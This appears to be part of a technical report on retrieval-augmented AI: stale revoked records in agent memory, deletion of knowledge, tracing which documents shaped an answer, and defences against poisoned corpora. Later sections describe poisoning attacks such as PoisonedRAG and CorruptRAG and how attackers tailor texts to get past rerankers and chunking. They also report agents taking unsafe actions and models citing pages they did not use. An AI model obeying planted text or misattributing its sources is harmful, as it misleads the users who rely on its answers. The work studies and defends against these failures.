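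The handbook's old page should therefore say "valid until 31 March" as well as "published in January", and the software should copy the expiry date into every chunk. Ranking newer documents higher also helps, but less. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

### Revoked records in agent memory

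Many memory systems deliberately keep outdated facts because an investigator may need to know, for example, which limit applied last March. They mark the old record as invalid and store the new one alongside it. This is called revocation, and it works only if something stops the agent from treating the old record as current.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) do this. They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked record that allowed a harmful action and a current one that forbade it. In one scenario, the old rule allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors. Others concerned deleting backups, reading out card numbers and transferring large sums. Nine models from six companies had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action after an ordinary search of the memory, ten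 times per scenario. As in most applications, the models saw the text of the records but not their dates or status.

None of the systems enforced revocation in every case, and they failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded the revocation.** When cognee, langmem and mem0 received the change as ordinary text, they stored both policies and marked neither as revoked in any of the nine scenarios.
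- **The system recorded it but hid it from the application.** Zep marked the old policy in six scenarios but returned it without the mark, so an application had no way to filter it out.
- **The system recorded and showed it but still returned the old policy.** Graphiti does this by default. mem0 does it only if an operator switches off a filter that is normally on.

To measure the harm in the last case, Shen and colleagues wrote both policies directly into Graphiti and into mem0 with its filter off, and checked that the old policy was marked. Both systems returned the old policy along with the new one every time, and ranked the old one first. Shen and colleagues suspect the wording affected the ranking, since old rules tended to be more absolute than their replacements. They wrote the rules themselves, so real policies might rank differently.

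The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate was 44.2% with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. With mem0's normal filter switched on, the agents never took the unsafe action. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest rate, at 60%, and Grok-4-Fast had the lowest, at 15%. GPT-5.5's rate was 33.3%, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The two rules were undated, so a model could not work out which was in force by reasoning.

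The scenario affected how often agents took the action even more than the model did. When nothing else in the prompt forbade the action, agents took it in 81% of trials. When the prompt explicitly prohibited it, the rate was 12.9%, and most of those cases came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups of trials used different scenarios, so the prohibition may not explain the whole difference.

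Shen and colleagues then compared several defences:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Removing revoked records before the model reads them | 0% |
| The read-time guard | 0% |

Telling the model to ignore superseded facts had little effect because the model could not identify them. Checking the chosen action worked better, but Shen and colleagues had provided the check with the text of the revoked rules, which a real application might not have.

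Shen and colleagues' read-time guard is a program that sits between the agent and its memory. It first withholds every record the memory has marked as revoked, then looks for pairs of records that appear to contradict each other. Two records count as a contradiction if they share at least 45% of the shorter one's content words and contain different numbers, opposite terms or a different count of negations. The guard withholds the older record if it can tell which is older. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version treated the lower-ranked record as the older one. With one memory system, it withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100%.

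This second step would catch "The hotel limit is 200 euros a night" if a newer record gives the limit as 150 euros. It would also flag "The hotel limit in Lisbon is 150 euros a night" and "The hotel limit in Paris is 220 euros a night" as contradictory and withhold the older one, even though both are correct.

The guard had mixed results when the systems had taken in the policies as ordinary text, without marks it could rely on. With the guard, mem0 produced no unsafe actions in 810 trials under either setting, compared with 5 and 24 when only marked records were filtered out. With Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 out of 810, because Zep had split single policies into several records and revoked just some of them. With cognee, unsafe actions rose from 44 to 53. Across all these systems, the guard withheld 22 of 132 current records. An operator should fix the memory's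 own marks and filters first and use the guard where that is impossible.

A provenance check would not have stopped any of this, because the old policy, like last year's handbook, came from the organisation and nobody had altered it. A cryptographic signature made when the policy entered the memory still verifies after the policy has been revoked. The agent needs to check whether a record is still valid when it reads it.

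### Conclusions that outlive the record

Filtering out the old rule may come too late if an agent has already acted on it. Suppose the assistant applies the old rule and writes the note "Lisbon hotel at 190 euros approved, within the limit". That note is new, so nothing marks it as revoked, and the next agent may take it as a precedent.

Shen and colleagues tested this with Graphiti. After an agent had taken an unsafe action, they stored its decision as a new record and gave other agents related tasks, this time filtering out revoked records. The agents still chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases on the first task and 83.1% on the third. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake instead, Graphiti discarded most of them and marked about half of the rest as superseded, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. An operator can reduce this risk by storing decisions separately from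 rules, or at least by recording which rule each decision relied on.

Having a second agent review the first one's work does not help if both read the same memory. When searches could still return revoked records and the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, a reviewer that had not seen its choice picked the same action 96.3% of the time. Filtering those records out of every agent's searches brought the rate to zero.

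Deleting a record can also leave its information in the system. Ding and colleagues found that many memory systems only make old records less likely to come up, so a suitable question can still retrieve them. Other systems let a user delete a record but keep the summaries and embeddings made from it. If the assistant's summary of last year's travel says that hotels cost "up to the 200-euro limit", deleting the original note won't change the summary.

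### Does deletion remove the knowledge?

Even if an operator deletes every copy of a document, the model may still reproduce its contents. To make deletion more dependable, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained a new kind of model to look facts up instead of memorising them, as described in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They now call it a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM).

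Another model first went through the training text, a copy of Wikipedia, and marked the specific facts in it. It stored each one as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, August 15th, 1769". This produced a database of 54.6 million entries. In the training text, a lookup request now stood before each value. Ordinary training penalises a model for every word it fails to predict, but here the looked-up values did not count:

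Loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens xₜ except the looked-up values

Training therefore did little to teach the model Napoleon's birth date, but it did teach the model to request the date from a database. When the model writes a lookup request, software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues from there. With 382 million parameters, the model scored 31.9% on a test of factual accuracy in biographies, compared with 14% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34% for a Llama model about 18 times its size. An operator removes a fact by deleting its entry from the database.

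Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether a deleted fact was gone by asking the model the same question under three conditions. In FULL, the database was complete. In DEL-ON, they deleted the fact, including versions under other names, but the model could still search the rest of the database. In DEL-OFF, they also switched off the search, so a correct answer had to come from the model's parameters.

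For a fact f with subject s, relation r and correct answer o, let Y(f, c) be the model's answer under condition c. Two measures then show where any surviving knowledge comes from:

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise

L(f) indicates leakage from the parameters, and R(f) indicates that the model answers correctly only with the help of the remaining database. For example, L is 1 if the model still gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States with the search switched off. R is 1 if it gives that answer only with the search on.

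Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 deletion tests, counting each fact six times, once for each way of asking about it. L averaged 0.11%, or about 13 cases. Far more answers survived through neighbouring entries in the database, and how many did so depended on what else the database contained. They also built small databases about countries, politicians and sports, with different kinds of neighbouring entries.

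| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other entries with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

The problem in the last row is larger than it first looks, because the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly before deletion and was still right about 40% as often afterward. In one case, Raeesi and Roed had deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, but the model found another entry that listed Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government, and it gave the deleted answer.

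Some of these answers may have survived because of how the search was set up. When no entry was similar enough to the request, the software returned the closest one anyway. If many entries contain the same answer, even a poor match can supply it by luck. A search that could return nothing might have left fewer correct answers. Raeesi and Roed also tested only one model, and their own databases held 100 to 240 facts each, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. Still, to delete a fact, an operator has to search for other entries that state or imply it, as well as for the entry itself.

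Ordinary models with retrieval do not show the same near-zero leakage. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues point out in *CO-LMLM* (2026) that an ordinary model keeps its factual knowledge in its parameters even when it can also search documents. It could still name the US capital after every page about Washington was deleted. Deletion works better for a company's hotel limit, because a model that has never trained on the handbook can at most guess the number.

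Feldman and colleagues also built a newer LMLM that searches with vectors instead of written requests. Switching off its database cut its score on difficult factual questions from 21.2% to 0.7%, but its score on completing simple statements fell only from 47.4% to 27.4%. Switching off the database therefore does not always bring a model's factual accuracy close to zero. The 27.4% may overstate how many facts the parameters held, because some completions are easy to guess from the wording.

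### Knowledge that returns through retrieval

Conversely, a model may lack some knowledge in its parameters and get it back from a document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by removing related documents before training. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests but scored close to chance when they had to judge answers about dangerous biology one at a time.

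Removing knowledge before training was far more durable than suppressing it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of the topic. It made the models worse at using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers both trained the model further on the topic and supplied the abstract.

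Even if the expenses assistant's model is trained only on the new handbook, it will repeat the old limit if the search returns last year's page. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this effect. A provider that runs its own model could leave sensitive knowledge out of training, keep it in a separate database and let the model search that database only for trusted users.

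## Did the answer come from the documents or from the model?

Suppose the finance department has replaced the old handbook page everywhere, but the expenses assistant still tells an employee that a hotel in Lisbon may cost 200 euros a night, and cites the handbook. The saved prompt contains three passages. The first, from the handbook, gives a limit of 150 euros and adds that higher limits apply in some cities. The second, a post on the staff forum, says that Lisbon is expensive, so 200 is fine. The third is about meal allowances.

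The citation makes it look as if the 200 came from the handbook. To check this, a monitor has to distinguish four facts.

| Fact | How to establish it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The document was retrieved | Look in the saved prompt | True of all three passages |
| The answer cites it | Read the answer | True of the handbook only |
| It supports the claim | Read the document | True of the forum post only |
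| It changed the answer | Run the model again without it | Not yet known |

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a page, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, while a search for causes should lead to the misread page. The distinction also applies to an agent's actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, points out that a false memory record can cause an action without supporting anything.

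The 200 may also have come from the model's parameters, in which case none of the three passages caused it.

### When a document contradicts the training

Older experiments got different results on which source models follow when a document contradicts their training. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the documents. The first experiment swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text no longer fit, while the second used fluent new passages.

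Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works. Each model first answered without a document and then received one sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 98.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%.

Most models resisted the sentence more when it was added as a new source after their own answer in the conversation. They resisted most on well-known subjects. In another test, with 100 of the questions, the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

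| Model | Followed the document after answering, obscure subjects | Followed it after answering, well-known subjects | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

All five models followed the document almost every time the prompt told them to use only that. The instruction mattered more than how well the model knew the fact. Retrieval system operators usually tell the model to rely on the documents, so the expenses assistant will probably repeat whatever limit it reads. Telling it to trust its own knowledge would not help with a private hotel limit.

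These rates come from tests that used single invented sentences, and real documents may change models' answers less often. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, real but outdated guidance led two models to change only about a third of their correct answers, unless the prompt included an instruction to trust it. GPT-5.5 also answered only 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly without a document, so the answers it changed were often already wrong.

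*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model's resistance to a contradicting document is better predicted by how changeable or disputed a fact is than by how popular it is. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested stable facts, such as who directed a film. A model's answer about a tax rate could be harder to correct with a document than its answer about a film credit, because the training data may contain a different rate for each year.

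### How often do citations support their claims?

A citation in an AI-written report usually leads to a real page on the right subject, but that page is less likely to support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web and then checked the pages they cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but they supported only 48% of its claims.

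Models supported a smaller share of their claims when they searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that too much information overloaded the models. Longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support. Their software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which may lower the scores of models that cite sparingly.

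In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured what percentage of the claims that need a citation have one that supports them. They tested reports by three open-source research systems and found 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several agents, so they traced the errors back through the agents' notes. In AI-Q, the lead agent, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors. About 30% of the lead agent's errors were claims that its notes did not support, and the rest were faulty or missing citations. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often invented a statistic and cited a page that did not contain it.

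Telling AI-Q's lead agent not to use information without a citation raised its score from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of tasks. Replacing the other agents' notes with direct excerpts from the web pages had about the same effect. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain part of either gain.

Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The systems, questions and grading all differed, so these figures can't be ranked against each other. Onweller et al. and Hirsch et al. also used language models as graders. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) warns that such graders can rely more on what they learned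 in training than on the text they are supposed to check against.

A citation may support a claim even though the model did not use the cited page to write its answer. A model can write the answer first and then attach whichever passage looks suitable. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this with a 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

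The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. These rates show how easily a few matching words can move a citation, but the share of everyday citations that name a page the model didn't use could be higher or lower.

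### Removing one document at a time

To measure a document's influence, a monitor deletes it from the saved prompt, runs the model again and compares the two answers. Everything else has to stay the same, including the settings that control randomness. Even then, answers can vary between runs. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol twice on identical inputs, and the model's answers switched between right and wrong on 3% of the control questions.

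Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing texts. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define influence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let q be the question, R the set of retrieved documents and rᵢ the document to test. Then

Influence(rᵢ) = D_KL( p(· | q, R) ‖ p(· | q, R without rᵢ) ) = Σₐ p(a) × ln( p(a) / p₋ᵢ(a) )

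Here p(a) is the probability of answer a with all the documents, and p₋ᵢ(a) is its probability without document i. For each possible answer, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is with document i than without it. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by p(a). If removing the document changes no probability, the result is 0.

For the Lisbon question, suppose the model would only ever answer 200 or 150. With all three passages in the prompt, it answers 200 with a probability of 90%. These are invented numbers for each removal:

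| Passage removed | Cited? | Probability of "200" without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Yes | 95% | 0.02 |
| Forum post | No | 10% | 1.76 |
| Meal allowances | No | 88% | 0.002 |

For the forum post, the calculation is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76. The answer came from the forum post, even though the assistant cited the handbook. An employee who saw only the citation would think the finance department had approved the 200.

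The model still produces 200 in 10% of cases without the forum post, either from its parameters or by misreading the other passages. Running the question with no documents would show how often it produces 200 from its parameters alone. Raeesi and Roed's deletion audit used the same idea when it switched off the search.

### Estimating influence from random removals

Removing sentences one at a time becomes expensive when the prompt contains hundreds of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, instead removes random groups. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying in the prompt. For every shortened prompt, software calculates how probable the original answer would be, without having the model write a new one. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

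ln( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant and d is the number of sentences. The value vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's estimated influence. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero. The method can therefore work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for 98 sentences.

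The weights also show whether a document made the answer more or less likely. On this scale, removing the forum post in the hotel example corresponds to a weight of about 4.4, and removing the handbook corresponds to about −0.7. The negative value means the handbook had made 200 slightly less likely, which the KL divergence alone does not show.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives they tried on two small models. But for ten whole documents, removing each in turn takes only eleven runs, so ContextCite saves runs only when there are many pieces to test. It also requires access to the model's probabilities. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to reduce computation further by training a predictor once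 on a model's attention, the internal weights that link each word to earlier ones. The predictor can then estimate the effects of removing text for new answers.

### ProvenAI's four verdicts

Faizan and Alharthi's system, ProvenAI, combines citations with removal tests. They ran it on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They gave a model with 3 billion parameters ten passages per question. The model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly and scored 71.6% on a measure they call citation fidelity.

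Citation fidelity measures how well the titles of the cited articles match the titles that human annotators marked as evidence. It accounts for both wrong and missing citations. A title can match even if the retrieved passage does not support the sentence it follows, so the 71.6% cannot be compared with the figures from Onweller and colleagues.

The software that ran the model did not provide probabilities, so ProvenAI estimates influence from the text:

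φ(rᵢ) = 0.8 × (difference in words) + 0.2 × (difference in citations)

Each difference is the share of the two answers' combined words or citations that appear in only one answer. ProvenAI then gives every retrieved document one of four verdicts.

| | φ at or above the threshold | φ below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

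Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for the 7,405 questions because of its cost, and examined influence only in individual examples. In the one they describe, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two articles. ProvenAI classed one article as used and the other as a hallucinated citation, and it classed seven of the eight uncited passages as influential.

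The average φ in that example was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage must have changed nearly all of the wording. That seems implausible for a question about nationality unless the model was mostly rephrasing the same answer. For the hotel question, a monitor should compare the amounts in the two answers and ignore the wording around them.

The threshold is another weakness. ProvenAI uses the median φ of the retrieved documents, with a fixed minimum in case all the values are close to zero. At least half of any set of numbers lies at or above its median, so whenever the median exceeds that minimum, at least half the documents automatically count as influential. In the hotel example, the scores are 0.002, 0.02 and 1.76, so the median is 0.02. That is the handbook's own score, so the handbook would count as "used" unless the minimum were higher.

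An operator could set a more informative fixed threshold by deleting unrelated text of the same length as the document and measuring how much the answer changes. The document would count as influential only if removing it changes the answer clearly more than that. Yuan and colleagues made this kind of comparison by covering random lines on a page as well as the lines with the answer.

### The cost of removal tests

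Testing ten documents takes about eleven runs, one with all ten and one with each document left out. For the 7,405 HotpotQA questions, that would have meant about 81,000 runs. They can be run in parallel, so the main problem is expense rather than delay.

Testing an agent takes more computation, because removing a document from an early search can change every later search. If the expenses assistant reads ten documents in each of five searches, removing each document in turn means repeating the task about fifty times, with the payment system disconnected so that the test runs don't file real claims. An operator might reserve such tests for large payments, a random sample of answers, or complaints. Removing all the forum posts together, then all the handbook pages, would take only one run per source.

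### What a removal test can miss

Removing passages one at a time misses the influence of duplicates. Suppose the prompt also contained a travel guide that repeats the forum post's figure of 200 euros. Removing either the post or the guide would change little because the other would still be there. Both would seem unimportant, although together they produced the answer. Several copies of a poisoned page could escape notice in the same way.

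Yuan and colleagues measured this effect with long PDF documents. They chose questions whose answers appeared in several places, such as a chart and a sentence describing it, and covered these places with grey boxes. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 32 of the questions correctly before anything was covered. Of those answers, 94% were still correct when the place that annotators had marked as the source was covered, and 53% were still correct when every known copy was covered. So for 41% of the answers, covering only the marked place would wrongly suggest that the fact in the document did not matter. For three smaller models, this share was 46 to 56%.

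ContextCite has the same problem because its equation assumes that the effects of separate sentences add up. When a fact appeared more than once, the original passage received only about a third of its usual score.

Such copies are common. Yuan and colleagues found them for about a fifth of the questions in one test set, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. They also had a model search for copies so that software could cover them all at once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this reduced the share of surviving answers from 94% to 69%. Covering every known copy reduced it to 53%, so the search had missed some. Covering all copies together shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but it can't show which copy the model used.

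Another approach is to test each document alone, since each copy would then produce the answer by itself. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) scores each document by comparing how uncertain the model is with that document alone and with all of them. In 86% of 3,000 wrong answers caused by a planted document, that document received the highest score. Asking the model to identify the document worked almost as well, at about 82% on average. The score also measures the model's confidence rather than the content of its answer. The handbook alone might make the assistant very sure of 150, and the handbook would then score highly even if the assistant's actual answer was 200.

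An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a document had no effect. Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a word whose probability falls from 90% to 60% when a document is removed, while the only alternative rises from 10% to 40%. A model that always picks the most likely word would write the same text both times. Yet by their formula the document's influence is 0.23 (they print 0.092, an arithmetic error), more than ten times the handbook's influence in the hotel example. One more document supporting the alternative word might then be enough to change the answer.

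The fact may also have been in the model's training data. If so, removing a page that supports the answer may leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used the page. Removal tests should therefore be more informative for facts from private company documents than for general knowledge.

If an agent read a forum post only in an earlier search, removing documents from its last prompt can't show that the post influenced the answer. The monitor would have to go back to that search, remove the post and let the agent continue from there.

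## Can poisoned documents be spotted by their content?

Suppose the expenses assistant starts quoting the forged policy page with the 400-euro hotel limit. A removal test could show that the page produced the answer, but an employee may already have booked a room by then. Many defences try to keep such pages from reaching the model by examining their text, regardless of who wrote them.

### Why a few documents are enough

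A planted text works only if the search returns it for the question the attacker cares about and the model then gives the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, chose a wrong answer to each question and added five texts per question to the corpus. The search passed the five best matches to Google's PaLM 2, which wrote the answers. They assumed the attacker could not read the corpus or try out the search or the model.

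| Dataset | Genuine texts in the corpus | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (Bing searches) | 8,841,823 | 91% |

Without the planted texts, the system had answered 70 to 83% of these questions correctly.

The size of the corpus gave almost no protection. A planted text competes only with the few genuine ones that match the same question, so millions of pages about other subjects make no difference. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded for at least 94% of the questions. An operator who tried the system with ordinary questions would have seen nothing wrong, because the planted texts turned up in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of those answers.

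To work reliably, a poisoned text must be returned by the search and argue for the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, texts that the search always returned but that did not argue for the wrong answer succeeded 3% of the time. An agent that could search several times was harder to mislead than a system that searched once, but it still gave the attacker's answer to 52 to 72% of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, a later attack that needs only one text per question. AgentPoison and similar attacks plant records in an agent's memory instead of in the documents it searches.

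Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, studied the retrieval condition alone, on two small scientific and medical collections. The number of words a planted page shared with the question mattered most. For BM25, the rest of the page made almost no difference. An attacker needed to guess only part of the question. One test used a hybrid of word matching and an older kind of semantic search, with five planted pages per question. On long questions, pages that shared two randomly chosen words with the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and pages that shared four did so 89.5% of the time.

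Reading a random sample will rarely uncover so few documents, and automatically screening a whole corpus produces too many false alarms. If a filter caught every planted text and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine ones, it would flag about 10,000 genuine documents in a corpus of a million to find the five planted ones. Applied to the 50 passages retrieved for a question, the same filter would raise about one false alarm every two questions, which is one reason to check passages after retrieval. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, sort defences by whether they act at retrieval, at reranking, while the model writes, or afterwards, when someone traces a bad answer.

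Few of these studies report detection and false-alarm rates. They usually report how many questions the system still answers correctly and the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer.

### Odd or repeated text

One of the oldest filters measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. It would catch a page of random characters, but planted text now usually comes from a language model and reads well. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most of their planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average perplexity of 55 for planted texts and 32 for genuine ones on Natural Questions, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them. Planted text is often more fluent than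 genuine web text, according to *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), so a perplexity filter may flag a genuine forum post and miss a planted text.

Filtering out exact duplicates did not reduce attack success, which stayed at 97%, 99% and 91% when Zou and colleagues removed texts with matching digital fingerprints. The five poisoned texts for each question made the same false claim in different words, and changing even one character produces a new fingerprint.

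Another defence was to reword each question before the search so that it would match the planted texts less closely, but the attack's success rate fell only to 87%, 93% and 79%. Giving the model 50 passages instead of 5 helped more, because at most five of the 50 could be planted. On HotpotQA, this reduced the success rate from 99% to 41%. However, this requires a much longer prompt, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

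Since planted pages tend to repeat the question's words, a filter could reject pages that match the question too closely. Sung and colleagues tested this with a score for how many of the question's words a page contains, giving more weight to rare words. Rejecting pages that scored 95% or higher removed every planted page that repeated the whole question. But when planted pages used only four of the question's words, at least one still appeared in the top ten for 78% of the targeted questions on one collection and 22% on the other. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut these figures to 5.3% and 0.3%, but it also made search much worse, because a page that answers a question usually contains the question's words too. Without any attack, ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.082 on the first collection and from 0.267 to 0.065 on the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

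### How the retrieved passages group together

Five texts that promote the same wrong answer are likely to resemble one another. The first layer of TRIS, the defence built by Bin Munir and colleagues, tries to use this similarity to filter them out. It re-embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a second model, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps only the largest group. This removes the planted texts if they form a small group of their own.

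On Natural Questions, this layer alone reduced attack success from 67% to 33%, but it also discarded many genuine passages. In a test with planted texts that did not repeat the question word for word, it removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages per question. It removed about 2.5 of the five planted texts (a detection rate of 50%) and about 14.5 of the 45 genuine passages (a false-alarm rate of 32%). Removing 17 passages at random would have caught 34% of the planted texts, so the grouping was only moderately better than chance. Many of the genuine passages it removed probably ranked low, so losing them would have mattered little, but a private fact may appear in only one passage.

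Bin Munir and colleagues had expected the second embedding model to help, because attackers aim their texts at the first one, but attacks succeeded 32% of the time with the second model and 33% with the first. With only five passages, attacks on the defended system succeeded 85 to 93% of the time, which they attribute to the difficulty of grouping so few passages. Another possible reason is that when five planted texts compete for five places, the planted texts form the largest group. An attacker who knows the rule can try to make this happen, or write texts that blend in with the genuine passages.

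### Reranking and chunking

Many working systems already include a reranker, which provides a partial defence although it was not designed as one. It processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect when a passage repeats the question without fitting it well. Yang and colleagues trained a small reranker on genuine documents only. They also attached the question to every candidate passage before scoring, which cancelled the advantage of planted texts that already contained it. The figures below show attack success on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

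| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, attacker has no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, attacker has a copy of the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Without an attack, the reranker raised the share of correct answers from 33.4% to 37.4%. But an attacker who expects a reranker can tailor planted texts to it (last two rows). When the attacker had a copy of the reranker, even a single planted text succeeded 58.6% of the time. Small rerankers are often public, and texts tailored to one usually worked against another too.

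In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks on six language models. The attacks succeeded 84 to 96% of the time in a system with only a search step and a model. When the system also split documents into chunks and reranked them, success fell to between 12 and 37%.

Nie and colleagues attribute much of this drop to chunking, which splits up planted documents. They measured the effect by dividing the best chunk's match with the question by the whole document's match with it. With chunks of 128 characters, documents from the earlier attacks typically kept about a third of their original match. In these experiments, a chunk needed to keep about 70% to survive reranking reliably.

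They then wrote documents in which each chunk would work on its own. These kept 81% of their match at the same chunk size, and the attack succeeded 89 to 96% of the time in the full system. The most effective defensive setting combined very small chunks with an embedding model that reads the whole document before splitting it, but the attack still succeeded 70 to 77% of the time. The realistic pipeline therefore stops attackers who prepared for a simpler one. Operators should still use a reranker because it improves the answers, but they shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker who knows it is there.

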